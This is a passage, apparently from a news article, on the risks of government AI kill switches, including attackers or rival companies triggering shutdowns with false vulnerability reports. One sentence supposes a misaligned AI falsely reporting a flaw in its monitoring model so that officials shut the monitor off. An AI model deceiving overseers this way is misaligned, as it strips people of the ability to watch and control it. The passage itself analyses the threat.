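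Attackers could also try to trigger a shutdown with false information, without tampering with the chips or keys. After the June order, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, asked whether the government would use a kill switch every time a vulnerability surfaced, "regardless of who makes the claim". All complex software has flaws, so a company that wanted to hurt a competitor could probably find one to report. A misaligned AI might likewise report a flaw in the model that monitors it. If officials believed the report, they would switch off the wrong AI, however secure their key was.
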